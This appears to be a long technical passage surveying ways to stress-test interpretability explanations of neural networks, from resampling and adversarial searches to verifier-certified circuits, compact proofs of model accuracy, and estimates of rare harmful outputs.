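To find out what the IOI circuit was missing, Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads that would help it reproduce GPT-2's mistakes. They added 63 combinations of head and position, then tested the enlarged circuit under mean ablation on 26,000 new prompts. GPT-2 made 225 mistakes on these prompts.

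| Circuit | Agreement on mistakes | Agreement on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.2% | 99.3% |
| With the selected heads restored | 75.1% | 98.9% |
| Original, with a fixed bias towards the repeated name | 20.4% | 98.9% |

The enlarged circuit reproduced 137 more mistakes and lost 106 correct answers. Giving the original circuit a general bias toward the wrong name achieved much less. Adding similar sets of randomly chosen heads gave between 17.3% and 41.3% agreement on mistakes, with a median of 29.3%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the circuit's larger size, but most of it depends on which heads the researchers added.

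The restored heads had two main effects. Some changed the signal from the S-Inhibition Heads, which normally reduce the Name Movers' attention to the repeated name. Inserting only this changed signal into the original circuit reproduced 120 of the 137 additional mistakes. Other restored heads, in the first layer, changed how the network represents the correct name before later heads attend to it. Inserting the resulting change in the Name Movers' keys reproduced 35 of the mistakes. The two sets overlap because either change alone can cause the mistake on some prompts.

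The object in the sentence often contributed to these errors. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads took from the object, such as "bone", with information from "snack", the enlarged circuit chose the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they also prevented the S-Inhibition Heads from responding to the replacement, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared.

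The object is irrelevant to which name is right, so its influence could easily look like noise in a test based on average performance. These experiments show that the object affects the answer through particular heads in a repeatable way. They don't show which property of the word "bone" is responsible, and the enlarged circuit still misses about a quarter of the mistakes.

Under resampling, the added heads also raised agreement on mistakes from 40.9% to 60.9% and on correct answers from 91.4% to 97.7%. The original circuit therefore seems to lack heads that contribute to GPT-2's correct answers as well as its mistakes, even though the circuit looked almost perfect on correct answers under mean ablation.

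## Searching for the inputs and replacements that break an explanation

A researcher can search for failures that an average hides. They can look for the pairs of inputs on which a circuit differs most from the full network, for missing details that would change an explanation's predicted score, or for the most damaging combination of parts to remove. Any of these searches can show that an explanation is wrong, but a search that finds no failure is weaker evidence that the explanation is right, because a better search might have found one.

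### The worst of a million input pairs

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for bad pairs in the IOI circuit, the docstring circuit and a circuit for a "greater-than" task. In the last task, GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" and should choose a two-digit number above 94. For each task, they took 1,000 reference inputs and 1,000 source inputs, tried all one million pairings, and recorded the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's.

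They also ran a milder version with a million matched pairs. The matched sources had the same place and object in IOI, and the same event and century in the greater-than task. In the docstring task, they differed only in some of the parameter names.

| Circuit | Sources | Mean (nats) | 99th percentile | Largest found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Any | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
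| Docstring | Any | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Any | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

If the full model were almost certain of one answer, a divergence of 14.64 nats would mean that the circuit gave that answer a probability of about 1 in 2.3 million.

Allowing any source makes the test harsher than those researchers had used to find these circuits. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this by arguing that Wang and colleagues' account of IOI gives no role to the place or the object, so replacing information about them should do no harm. That seems a fair test of the account as written. But the IOI circuit had a mean of 5.15 nats, so it was already failing on typical pairs, and no search was needed to show this.

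The results for matched pairs are a stronger reason to search. The IOI circuit's mean divergence fell to 0.59 nats, but the largest was still 8.83, 15 times the mean. The inputs with large divergences look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob had a lot of fun at the house, and Jacob gave a necklace to someone. The full model favoured "Stephen" as the next word, while the circuit gave "Jacob" a high probability.

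### What the worst pairs have in common

Many of the IOI failures involved romantic objects. With any source allowed, six of the ten worst pairs had a reference sentence in which someone gave a kiss or a necklace, although these were only two of the eight possible objects. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped all the pairs by object, the circuit did especially badly at the high percentiles on sentences with kisses and necklaces. They suggest that some parts outside the circuit are inactive in most sentences and become active in romantic ones.

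The evidence for a specifically romantic mechanism is weak. The other four of the ten worst pairs, including the very worst, involved a basketball, and all four kisses came from the same sentence about Erica and Justin. Some other combinations of object and place also did badly. A safer conclusion is that the object affects the answer in a way the circuit leaves out. Zhang and colleagues later reached the same conclusion by tracing some of GPT-2's mistakes to the object in the sentence.

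In the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs used the same source input, a function whose parameters include "file", "filename" and "files". In all seven, the circuit's top prediction was "file", which was not a parameter of the reference function. Some part of the model outside the circuit can evidently carry a parameter name to the output strongly enough to override the circuit. Li and Janson would call this spoofing, but it still counts against any claim that the rest of the model is inert. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso could not find a general pattern that explained the docstring failures.

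The greater-than circuit held up best. Even on its ten worst pairs, its top answer was the same as the full model's. Every source year ended in 01, and the worst pairs had a reference year with high final digits, such as 1694. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso point out that very few numbers are correct after 94 and nearly all are correct after 01, so the two outputs should differ most on such pairs.

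This fits the pattern across years, but it cannot fully explain the large divergences. The matched sources also ended in 01, and they never produced a divergence above 0.60 nats. Most of the large divergences must therefore depend on also changing the event or the century.

### What a sampled maximum can establish

The largest divergence in a sample is a lower bound on the true maximum. The IOI circuit diverged from the full model by 14.64 nats on the worst sampled pair, but a pair outside the sample could be much worse. Random sampling is also a weak way to search because it doesn't use one bad pair to find others. The IOI sentences contained only eight objects, and Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso wonder what the circuit would do with an object outside that set, such as an atomic bomb that Mary plans to give someone.

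A sample can put an upper bound on a percentile, though. Sort n independent divergences from lowest to highest and take the k-th, where k is (p + ε)n rounded up and ε is a safety margin. This value is at least as large as the true p-th percentile unless k or more of the samples fall below that percentile. Each sample does so with probability p, so

P(the bound holds) = P(B ≤ k − 1)

where B follows a binomial distribution with n trials and success probability p. A simpler formula says that the probability is at least 1 − exp(−2nε²), but it demands many more samples. To bound the true 95th percentile by the sample's 96th with 95% confidence, the exact formula requires 1,282 samples and the simpler one 14,979.

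Because the million unmatched pairings count as only 1,000 independent samples, their 96th percentile is an upper bound on the true 95th percentile with 92% confidence. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew the matched pairs independently, which allows a much stronger bound. For IOI, the 99.99th percentile of that sample was 5.34 nats, and the exact formula makes it almost certain that at most one matched pair in 1,000 has a larger divergence. But the sample also included the pair at 8.83 nats, and limiting the divergence of even the rarest pairs requires a guarantee that covers every allowed pair.

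### Letting an adversary add to the explanation

In 2022, Redwood Research proposed another kind of search, which looks for details that an explanation should have included. Redwood credited most of the idea to the Alignment Research Center.

Causal scrubbing can accept a false explanation when ignoring a relationship makes the network look better, as in the example of split noise. Redwood Research therefore suggests checking whether an adversary can change the result by adding to the explanation:

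1. Run causal scrubbing on the original hypothesis h₁ to get its predicted average loss.
2. Let the adversary propose a second hypothesis h₂, which treats other details as important.
3. Join the two hypotheses and run causal scrubbing again.
4. If the predicted loss changes considerably, h₁ has left out something that matters.

The joined hypothesis allows a swap of activations only if h₁ and h₂ both allow it. Suppose a component represents whether a number is greater than 3 under h₁, and whether the number is even under h₂. Under the joined hypothesis, the component's activation on 5 can be swapped with its activation on 7, but not with its activation on 8. A single interpretation graph in which each node holds a pair of values, one from each hypothesis, gives the same result.

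Additions of this kind expose several of the false explanations that ordinary causal scrubbing accepts or overrates:

| False explanation | Detail the adversary adds | Predicted score before | Predicted score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The XOR network returns the second bit (average error) | The first bit matters if the second is 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The guessing network knows the answers in HARD mode (average points) | The mode matters | 2.625 | 0.25 |
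| Output is s plus two separate halves of the noise, with u left out (squared error) | Both halves come from the same input | 1 | 1.5 |

In the XOR example, the false explanation lets 00 swap with 10, and 01 swap with 11. The adversary exposes the mistake by forbidding only the swap between 00 and 10. The network is right on both of those inputs, so their error falls to zero, while the other two inputs still have an average error of 0.5. Forbidding both swaps would reproduce the network's real error of 0.5 and leave the mistake hidden.

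In the simpler case of the guessing game, once the explanation has to account for the mode, a HARD question can be swapped only with another HARD question, and the network answers "I don't know" to all of them. Causal scrubbing can no longer supply the network with answers it could not have computed.

Redwood Research did not know how to combine two hypotheses that rewrite the network in incompatible ways. If a researcher writes the output as (a + b) + (c + d) and an adversary writes it as (a + c) + (b + d), the researcher's hypothesis may specify which values of a + b are interchangeable, but the adversary's graph has no node for a + b. Some graphs can be combined by adding nodes that do nothing, but nobody knows how to combine others. Redwood Research called this "a pretty bad problem" because rewriting the graph is so useful in practice. It reported that the Alignment Research Center had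 worked on essentially the same problem for a while without solving it.

The explanations that survive this process might also be too complicated for people to understand. Redwood Research was less worried about that, since it expected AI systems or ordinary programs to be the main users of many explanations. It hoped for a test so reliable that people could search for explanations with powerful optimisation and still trust the ones that passed. Average-case causal scrubbing would be a poor choice for this, because the optimiser could find explanations whose errors cancel.

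### Choosing the single worst replacement

An adversary who adds detail to an explanation can rule out some replacements, but causal scrubbing still chooses at random among the rest. Always choosing the most damaging allowed replacement would be stricter, and can catch mistakes that no added detail would reveal.

Scheurer and colleagues' network that adds 2 to a sum is one example. The last number in its input, l, is +1 or −1, and the false explanation says that this number doesn't matter. If the test replaces it with l', the absolute error is

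2 + l' − l

which is never negative. The average error is therefore 2, plus the average of l', minus the average of l. Causal scrubbing always draws each source input, considered alone, from the original dataset, so l' and l have the same average. Forbidding swaps does not change this. The predicted error stays at 2 whatever the adversary adds, and the explanation passes.

Now suppose the adversary can choose l' directly and picks +1 every time. The error is 2 when l is +1 and 4 when l is −1, for an average of 3, and the explanation fails.

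The stricter test, which chooses the worst replacement, also rejects explanations that are right about averages. If the omitted part is pure noise, always inserting its most extreme value will usually increase the loss, even though the noise contains no information about the answer. The stricter test therefore measures whether a part is inert, while Redwood Research's version, which draws replacements at random, comes closer to testing whether the part is uninformative.

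### Searching over combinations of weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, went further and used an adversary to help find the explanation itself. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, splits a network's weights into simple pieces and tries to identify the few that matter at each token. It ablates weights rather than resampling activations, so it has no source inputs.

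The method approximates each weight matrix W as a sum of pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ, summed over every subcomponent c

The subcomponent reads from the direction v_c in the matrix's input and writes to the direction u_c. A remainder term makes up any difference from W. A second neural network takes the original network's activations as input and gives each subcomponent an importance g_c between 0 and 1 at each token. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 has to stay, while removing any fraction of one with an importance of 0 should be harmless.

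To test these claims, the researchers multiply each subcomponent by a mask

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

where r_c can be anything from 0 to 1. If g_c is 1, the mask is always 1. If g_c is 0, the mask equals r_c, so the test can keep the subcomponent, remove it or keep part of it. The remainder always has an importance of 0. With W'(r) as the masked weights, the loss for an input x is

KL( f(x; W) ‖ f(x; W'(r)) )

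During training, the method computes this loss once with random values of r and once with values that an adversary has adjusted, step by step, to make the loss as large as it can. It weights the two losses equally. Further penalties encourage few important subcomponents at each token, discourage subcomponents that are important too often, and keep the remainder small.

Bushnaq and colleagues note that working on weights avoids choosing a replacement value for activations. But shrinking a subcomponent towards zero is also a choice, and it somewhat resembles zero ablation.

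### Why every combination should be harmless

A weaker test would remove all the unimportant subcomponents at once and check that the output stayed the same. Bushnaq and colleagues use a lookup table to show why this is not enough. For every input in a dataset, someone could invent a subcomponent that gives the right output on that input, and call it important there and nowhere else. One last subcomponent, labelled unimportant on every input, would make them all add up to the network's real weights. These subcomponents would pass the test because each invented one gives the right output by itself, even though together they are only a list of memorised answers.

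For example, suppose a network has a single weight that multiplies its input by 3, and the dataset has two inputs. The false decomposition splits the weight into a component of 3 for the first input, another 3 for the second, and a leftover −3, which add up to the correct total of 3. On the first input, only the first component is supposed to matter.

| Components kept on the first input | Effective weight |
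|---|---|
| All of them | 3 |
| Only the first | 3 |
| The first and second | 6 |
| The first and the leftover | 0 |

Removing both supposedly unimportant components leaves the output unchanged, so the false decomposition passes the weaker test. It fails if the test removes only one of them.

Bushnaq and colleagues want to combine explanations of single inputs into explanations of whole behaviours, and eventually of the whole network. If one set of components explains the first input and another explains the second, the network should still handle both inputs when both sets are present. But in the lookup table, the two sets interfere with each other.

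There are far too many combinations to try them all, so the method relies on an adversary. When the researchers trained with random masks instead of the adversary, they could later find masks that made the network's output worse than random guessing.

### A harder search finds more damage

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They ended up with about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token. Random masks raised the model's cross-entropy loss on ordinary text from 2.71 to 2.84. By this measure the explanation looks fairly good, although the model had already reached 2.84 after about 27% of its training.

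The adversary's results depended heavily on how long it searched:

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

After 20 search steps, the model's text was not yet complete nonsense. After 320, the masks had destroyed the model's behaviour, although they removed only parts that were supposed to be unimportant. The divergence was still rising when the search ended, so 40.22 is only a lower bound on the worst case for that batch of text. A claim that an explanation survives adversarial testing therefore means little without the number of search steps.

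The team also tested explanations of single predictions. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6% after "lost". They searched without an adversary for the fewest subcomponents that could produce this prediction, and found six. These form two sensible pathways, one carrying the information that a princess is female and the other responding to the verb "lost".

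| Subcomponents identified as important | Probability of "her" with random masks | With adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|
| 6, found without an adversary | 96.9% | below 0.05% |
| 150, found with an adversary | 99.9% | 44.3% |

Four search steps were enough to break the smaller explanation. Using random masks to find the important subcomponents did not help much either. The resulting explanation had 14 subcomponents, and the adversary again pushed the probability below 0.05%.

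Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six subcomponents are sufficient to produce "her" but do not suppress the pathways that would produce other words. The high score with random masks was a sign of this problem, since the full model predicts "her" with much less confidence. Even the larger explanation has this problem, and the researchers do not claim to understand all of it.

In the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team writes that these results cast some doubt on most of the subnetworks that other researchers have found, often using random or resampled ablation without an adversary. The worry is reasonable, but the experiment does not test those subnetworks directly. Many consist of whole attention heads, and the researchers who found them replaced activations instead of shrinking weights. Some claimed only that their subnetwork was sufficient, and the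 six subcomponents would meet that standard.

### How much robustness to demand

Bushnaq and colleagues do not think an explanation should survive every possible mask. A network can store more circuits than it has neurons, and those not in use on a given input still add a little interference. This is normally harmless because the contributions mostly cancel, but an adversary can keep the ones that push in the same direction and remove the rest.

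For example, suppose that 10,000 unused subcomponents each change a logit by 0.01, half upwards and half downwards, so their effects cancel. Random masks typically change the logit by about 0.3, but an adversary that removes all the negative contributions changes it by 50. An explanation that treats these subcomponents as unimportant would therefore fail the test, although most people would consider it a good description of what the network does.

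To limit this problem, the researchers make the adversary use the same values of r for a whole batch of text when they evaluate a decomposition. Interference varies between inputs, so a mask that exploits it on one passage should do little damage on the next, while a mask that causes damage everywhere points to a systematic fault. The results in the table of search steps used shared values across a batch of 128 passages, so interference on individual passages is unlikely to account for all 40 nats. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the decomposition is less robust than they would like and could probably be made much more robust.

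They have no fully satisfying answer to how much is enough, but suggest a practical standard. An explanation should survive the ablations that people are likely to perform when they study or edit the model. Suppose someone removes the subcomponents that matter for biology to make the model forget the subject. The edited model should behave as before on other subjects. This edit is very unlikely to line up with the interference on some unrelated input, and if it did, the damage would probably affect few inputs.

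Adversarial additions to a causal scrubbing hypothesis need a similar limit. Suppose a network outputs s + u and the label is s + w, where u and w are independent coin flips worth +1 or −1. The explanation that u is only noise is correct, and causal scrubbing predicts the right squared error of 2. But an adversary can add the claim that u matters whenever it equals w. Causal scrubbing then keeps every match and reshuffles only the mismatches, so the predicted error falls to 1, and a test that counts any large change as a failure would reject the correct explanation.

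Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue for a stricter standard in safety-critical uses, because attackers and training processes are good at finding edge cases. Their argument applies most directly to inputs. A user of a deployed model can choose what to type but not which subcomponents to remove, so a damaging mask does not in itself endanger the intact model.

However, the practical standard depends on interference staying disorganised. If some unusual input made all 10,000 of those small contributions push the logit in the same direction, they would change it by 100 even with nothing removed. Bushnaq and colleagues' adversary searches over masks on ordinary text, so it would not find such an input. Someone who wants to rely on the explanation for safety would need to search over inputs as well.

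## Proving a bound over every allowed replacement

An adversarial search can find a damaging replacement, but it can't show that no worse one exists. For some small networks, software can calculate limits on the output that hold for every allowed replacement. Researchers have also used explanations to prove that a network reaches a certain accuracy. Both approaches become harder as networks grow. Methods that estimate very small failure probabilities need less computation, but they don't provide a proof.

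### The worst-case version of a resampling test

Hadad and colleagues call a circuit patching-robust if replacing everything outside it never changes the output by more than a chosen tolerance. Let Z be a region of inputs, such as every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 0.01 at each pixel. The circuit is patching-robust on a reference input x if

|f(x; z) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every z in Z

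where δ is the tolerance. A resampling test would draw z at random and average the change, while this definition limits the largest change. All the replacements come from the same z, so two unexplained parts may still cancel each other, as they can in path patching with a shared source.

Input-robustness is a separate property. Here the replacement is a constant c, such as zero, and the reference input varies:

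|g(z, c) − f(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z

A circuit can have either property without the other. For example, it can be patching-robust on three images but fail on a fourth, or input-robust with zeros but fail with other replacement values. Hadad and colleagues can also test both properties together by letting the reference and source inputs vary independently. Of the three tests, this comes closest to checking that the unexplained part is inert.

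### A bound by interval arithmetic

Suppose a single number z, between 0 and 1, determines the activations of two unexplained neurons:

u₁ = max(0, 100z − 99)

u₂ = max(0, 1 − 100z)

Together, the two neurons add 3u₁ + 2u₂ to a logit. On the reference input, z is 0.5, so both neurons output 0. Replacing their activations with those from the source input therefore raises the logit by the value of 3u₁ + 2u₂ on the source input.

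Interval arithmetic works out the lowest and highest possible value at each step:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| z | 0 | 1 |
| 100z − 99 | −99 | 1 |
| u₁ | 0 | 1 |
| 1 − 100z | −99 | 1 |
| u₂ | 0 | 1 |
| 3u₁ + 2u₂ | 0 | 5 |

This proves that no replacement can change the logit by more than 5. The true maximum is 3, which occurs when z is 1. The bound is too high because it allows both neurons to be active at once. This never happens, because u₁ is active only when z is above 0.99 and u₂ only when z is below 0.01.

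Splitting the region in half solves this. When z is between 0 and 0.5, u₁ is always 0 and the change is at most 2. When z is between 0.5 and 1, u₂ is always 0 and the change is at most 3. The exact bound for the whole region is therefore 3. Larger networks may need a great many splits.

If z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, each neuron's average activation is 0.005, so resampling changes the logit by 0.025 on average. That average is 40 times smaller than a tolerance of 1, but the largest change is three times that tolerance.

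### Certifying a circuit with a verifier

A neural-network verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output. It tries to prove that the condition holds throughout the region. A patching test involves two runs of the network, so Hadad and colleagues join two copies into a single model:

1. The first copy is the full network, which receives the source input z.
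2. The second copy computes only the circuit, on the reference input x. Extra connections supply the unexplained activations from the first copy.
3. The verifier lets z vary over the region and checks that the second copy's output stays within δ of f(x).

For input-robustness, both copies receive the same z and the unexplained activations in the second copy are constant.

To find a circuit, the researchers started with the whole network and worked backwards from the output, removing a component whenever the verifier could certify what remained. They used a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, and usually gave it 45 seconds per query. Exact verification is NP-hard for networks of this kind, so some queries timed out.

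The experiments used four small vision networks. One classifies handwritten digits, one everyday objects and one traffic signs, while the fourth uses runway images to guide a taxiing aircraft. The components are neurons in the digit network. In the other three, they are convolutional filters, which detect local patterns. Each circuit had to work on three images. The tolerance applies to the correct class's logit, or to the predicted number in the aircraft task.

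The table gives average circuit sizes and search times for patching-robust circuits. The last two columns show how often circuits found with zero or mean ablation were also patching-robust.

| Network | Components | Largest change per pixel | Tolerance | Certified circuit size | Search time | Robust, zero ablation | Robust, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 31 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 17.0 | 12 min | 58.0% | 55.7% |
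| Objects | 72 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 65.6 | 90 min | 46.4% | 33.3% |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 0.005 | 2 | 34.3 | 48 min | 38.0% | 40.5% |
| Runway | 8 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 5.4 | 3 min | 57.1% | 63.3% |

The circuits found by ordinary ablation were about the same size and took less than a second to find, but many of them failed. The failure rates leave out cases where the verifier ran out of time, which were 31% of the total for the object network. The experiment did not include circuits found by resampling, so it doesn't show how often those would fail. The certified circuit for the object network contains 91% of the filters, so the explanation leaves out only 9% of them.

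For input-robustness, the researchers compared certified circuits with circuits that they had checked only on the three images themselves. Both searches used zero ablation.

| Network | Largest change per pixel | Tolerance | Size, images only | Robust, images only | Certified circuit size | Search time for certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.01 | 2 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
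| Objects | 0.015 | 2 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| Traffic signs | 0.001 | 5 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| Runway | 0.005 | 0.92 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

The certified circuits needed only one to three more components on average. In these networks, checking a handful of inputs seems to miss a few components that matter on almost identical inputs.

### The choice of region

The regions in these experiments are very small. Hadad and colleagues say that changing each pixel of an image from the object dataset by up to 0.015 leaves it almost indistinguishable from the original. Even at 0.03, the source inputs are close copies of the reference image, whereas resampling often uses unrelated inputs. The certified test is stricter in that it covers every source input in the region, but it allows a much narrower range of them.

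The size of the region has a large effect on the results. For the digit network, with the tolerance fixed at 0.5:

| Largest change per pixel | Robust, zero ablation | Robust, mean ablation | Certified circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 87.0% | 93.0% | 11.3 |
| 0.009 | 65.9% | 64.8% | 16.8 |
| 0.01 | 58.0% | 55.7% | 17.0 |
| 0.05 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 23.2 |

If the region contained only the reference image, every replacement would equal the original activation, and even an empty circuit would pass. Similarly, in a separate experiment, one search removed every component without exceeding the tolerance.

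A region wide enough to include unrelated images would be closer to ordinary resampling. But if a region allows each pixel to vary independently and contains two photographs, it also contains every pixel-by-pixel mixture of them, and most of these don't look like real photographs. A circuit might fail only on these mixtures. Text poses a further problem because words, unlike pixels, can't change by a small amount.

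So researchers have to choose a region, just as they have to choose a resampling distribution. But a worst-case test depends only on which source inputs are allowed, not on how common they are. In the earlier example of a component that detects French, one French text among the allowed sources would be enough to reveal the component's effect on an English reference input.

Hadad and colleagues also prove conditions under which their search always finds a circuit that cannot be made smaller by removing components. The guarantee requires that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. Ordinary tests do not ensure this, because adding one of two components that cancel each other can make a passing circuit fail. The proof covers circuits that pass both robustness tests together, provided that the source region includes the reference region and that mixing activations the network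 can produce always gives activations it can also produce. Real networks probably rarely meet the last condition, given Grant and colleagues' result about swapping coordinates.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

A proof can also use an explanation's claims about the circuit itself. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLPs, to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They then proved a minimum accuracy for each transformer over all 16.8 million possible inputs. The transformers were right 99.92% of the time on average.

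The researchers describe their proofs as "pessimal ablation", which means giving the unexplained parts the values that do the most harm. The proofs guarantee a minimum average accuracy even in this worst case, but the model may still fail on some inputs.

Their explanation is that the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

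The most direct proof runs the model on every input. A shorter one checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The head's output is a weighted average of what it reads, so if the model is right on the relevant simpler inputs, it must also be right on the full input. For (5, 9, 40, 12), the simpler inputs contain only 40, 12 and 5, or only 40, 12 and 9, with 12 last. Even shorter proofs use the claim about attention to group the smaller numbers together and assume the worst case for each group.

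| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group smaller numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for shared terms | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Group smaller numbers and simplify two of the model's calculations | 2 million | 61.0% |

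The explanation lets the second proof use about four million times less computation than the first, while lowering the proved accuracy by less than five percentage points. The shared-terms correction addresses the same problem as in the interval example. Computing the worst case for two terms separately may give a number they share two different values at once. Accounting for part of this overlap doubled the proved accuracy.

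Gross and colleagues also found that bounds tended to be tighter for models whose attention followed the simple rule more closely, even when the proofs were equally long. A bound can therefore help measure how accurate an explanation is. But a weak bound may come from a poor proof strategy, so it doesn't show that the explanation is wrong.

### Why small errors compound

A proof has to account for parts of a network that seem unimportant in an ablation test. When Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent part of the attention calculation to zero, average accuracy stayed at 99.9%, but a proof still needs a limit on how much that part could harm performance.

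Proving a bound becomes difficult when several small errors combine. In these transformers, the matrix that determines attention between numbers has one pattern about 620 times as strong as the next, so approximating the whole matrix by that pattern works well. But the matrix is a product of four others, and approximating each one separately would save more computation. When the researchers tried this and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

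A formula from *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how this happens across layers. If eₗ is the new error in layer l, and that layer can enlarge existing errors by a factor of at most Kₗ, then the total error satisfies

εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + eₗ

If each layer can double the error it receives and add up to 0.01 of its own, the bound after ten layers is 10.23. The real error could be far smaller, because errors may partly cancel and layers seldom enlarge them as much as they could. But a proof can't use this to tighten the bound without an explanation of why it happens, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation.

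### Later work on compact proofs

Researchers have since applied compact proofs to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used them to check an explanation of networks that learn to combine the elements of a mathematical group. The proofs supported the explanation for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks without a useful bound turned out not to fit the explanation. This is evidence that failed proofs can reveal mistakes in an explanation. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gave an explanation and a formal proof for the MLP layer in networks that do modular addition, which earlier work had left largely unexplained.

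The method has been hard to use on larger models partly because people had to write a new proof for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* proposes a general recipe based on crosscoders, which describe activations in several layers using a shared set of features. The proof treats the features as acting separately, and its error includes a term for how much they interact.

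The researchers tried this on a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. They obtained meaningful bounds within individual MLP layers but not for the whole model. On average, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted for only 30% of the total size of the features' contributions, so the proof had to allow for a lot of interaction between features. Penalising interactions during the crosscoder's training raised this share to 60%, and the crosscoder reconstructed the activations almost as accurately. This makes the approach more promising, but it still can't provide a useful guarantee for even this small language model.

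*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead proves that a search method will return the same circuit after a limited number of changes to its dataset. This helps with reproducibility, but a stable circuit could still leave out something important.

### Estimating very small probabilities without a proof

If a worst-case proof is too difficult, a researcher can estimate how rare large failures are. In principle, this could include estimating how often a replacement changes the output by more than some threshold. The studies below instead estimate how often intact models produce rare outputs. Their methods can estimate probabilities far too small for ordinary sampling to measure, but they cannot rule out a failure.

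One method, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If a tenth of the cases that reach each of six thresholds pass it, the probability of passing all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. At each step, the method keeps the cases that pass and generates similar ones to test against the next threshold.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied this to the final activations of transformers with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice, for tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling often found no such inputs and gave an estimate of zero. An earlier method that recombines parts of different activations tended to overestimate the probability, especially for the rarest tokens.

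Splitting had less overall bias, but its errors varied more from token to token. It beat the best earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method benefited from its tendency to overestimate. Splitting also relies on an approximate model of how activations are distributed, and errors in that model caused some serious underestimates.

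The Alignment Research Center's method of following the distribution of activations through each layer has also improved. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested it on networks with four hidden layers and random weights. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would take, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Random sampling with that budget would nearly always give an estimate of zero.

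However, the method depends on the weights being random. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can create relationships between activations that the method does not track. Even matching random sampling on a 432-parameter model from the center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models, would count as a major breakthrough.

Importance sampling already works on chat models for the related problem of estimating how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then give each of those answers less weight to correct for this. For example, if the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give a certain harmful answer, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from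 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling would.

These rare answers occur in practice. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests when it always chose its most likely next token. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, without needing an altered one. It periodically shifts effort towards unfinished answers that seem more likely to become harmful. In the paper's safety tests, this was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling, but it could still miss harmful answers that show little sign of harm until the end.
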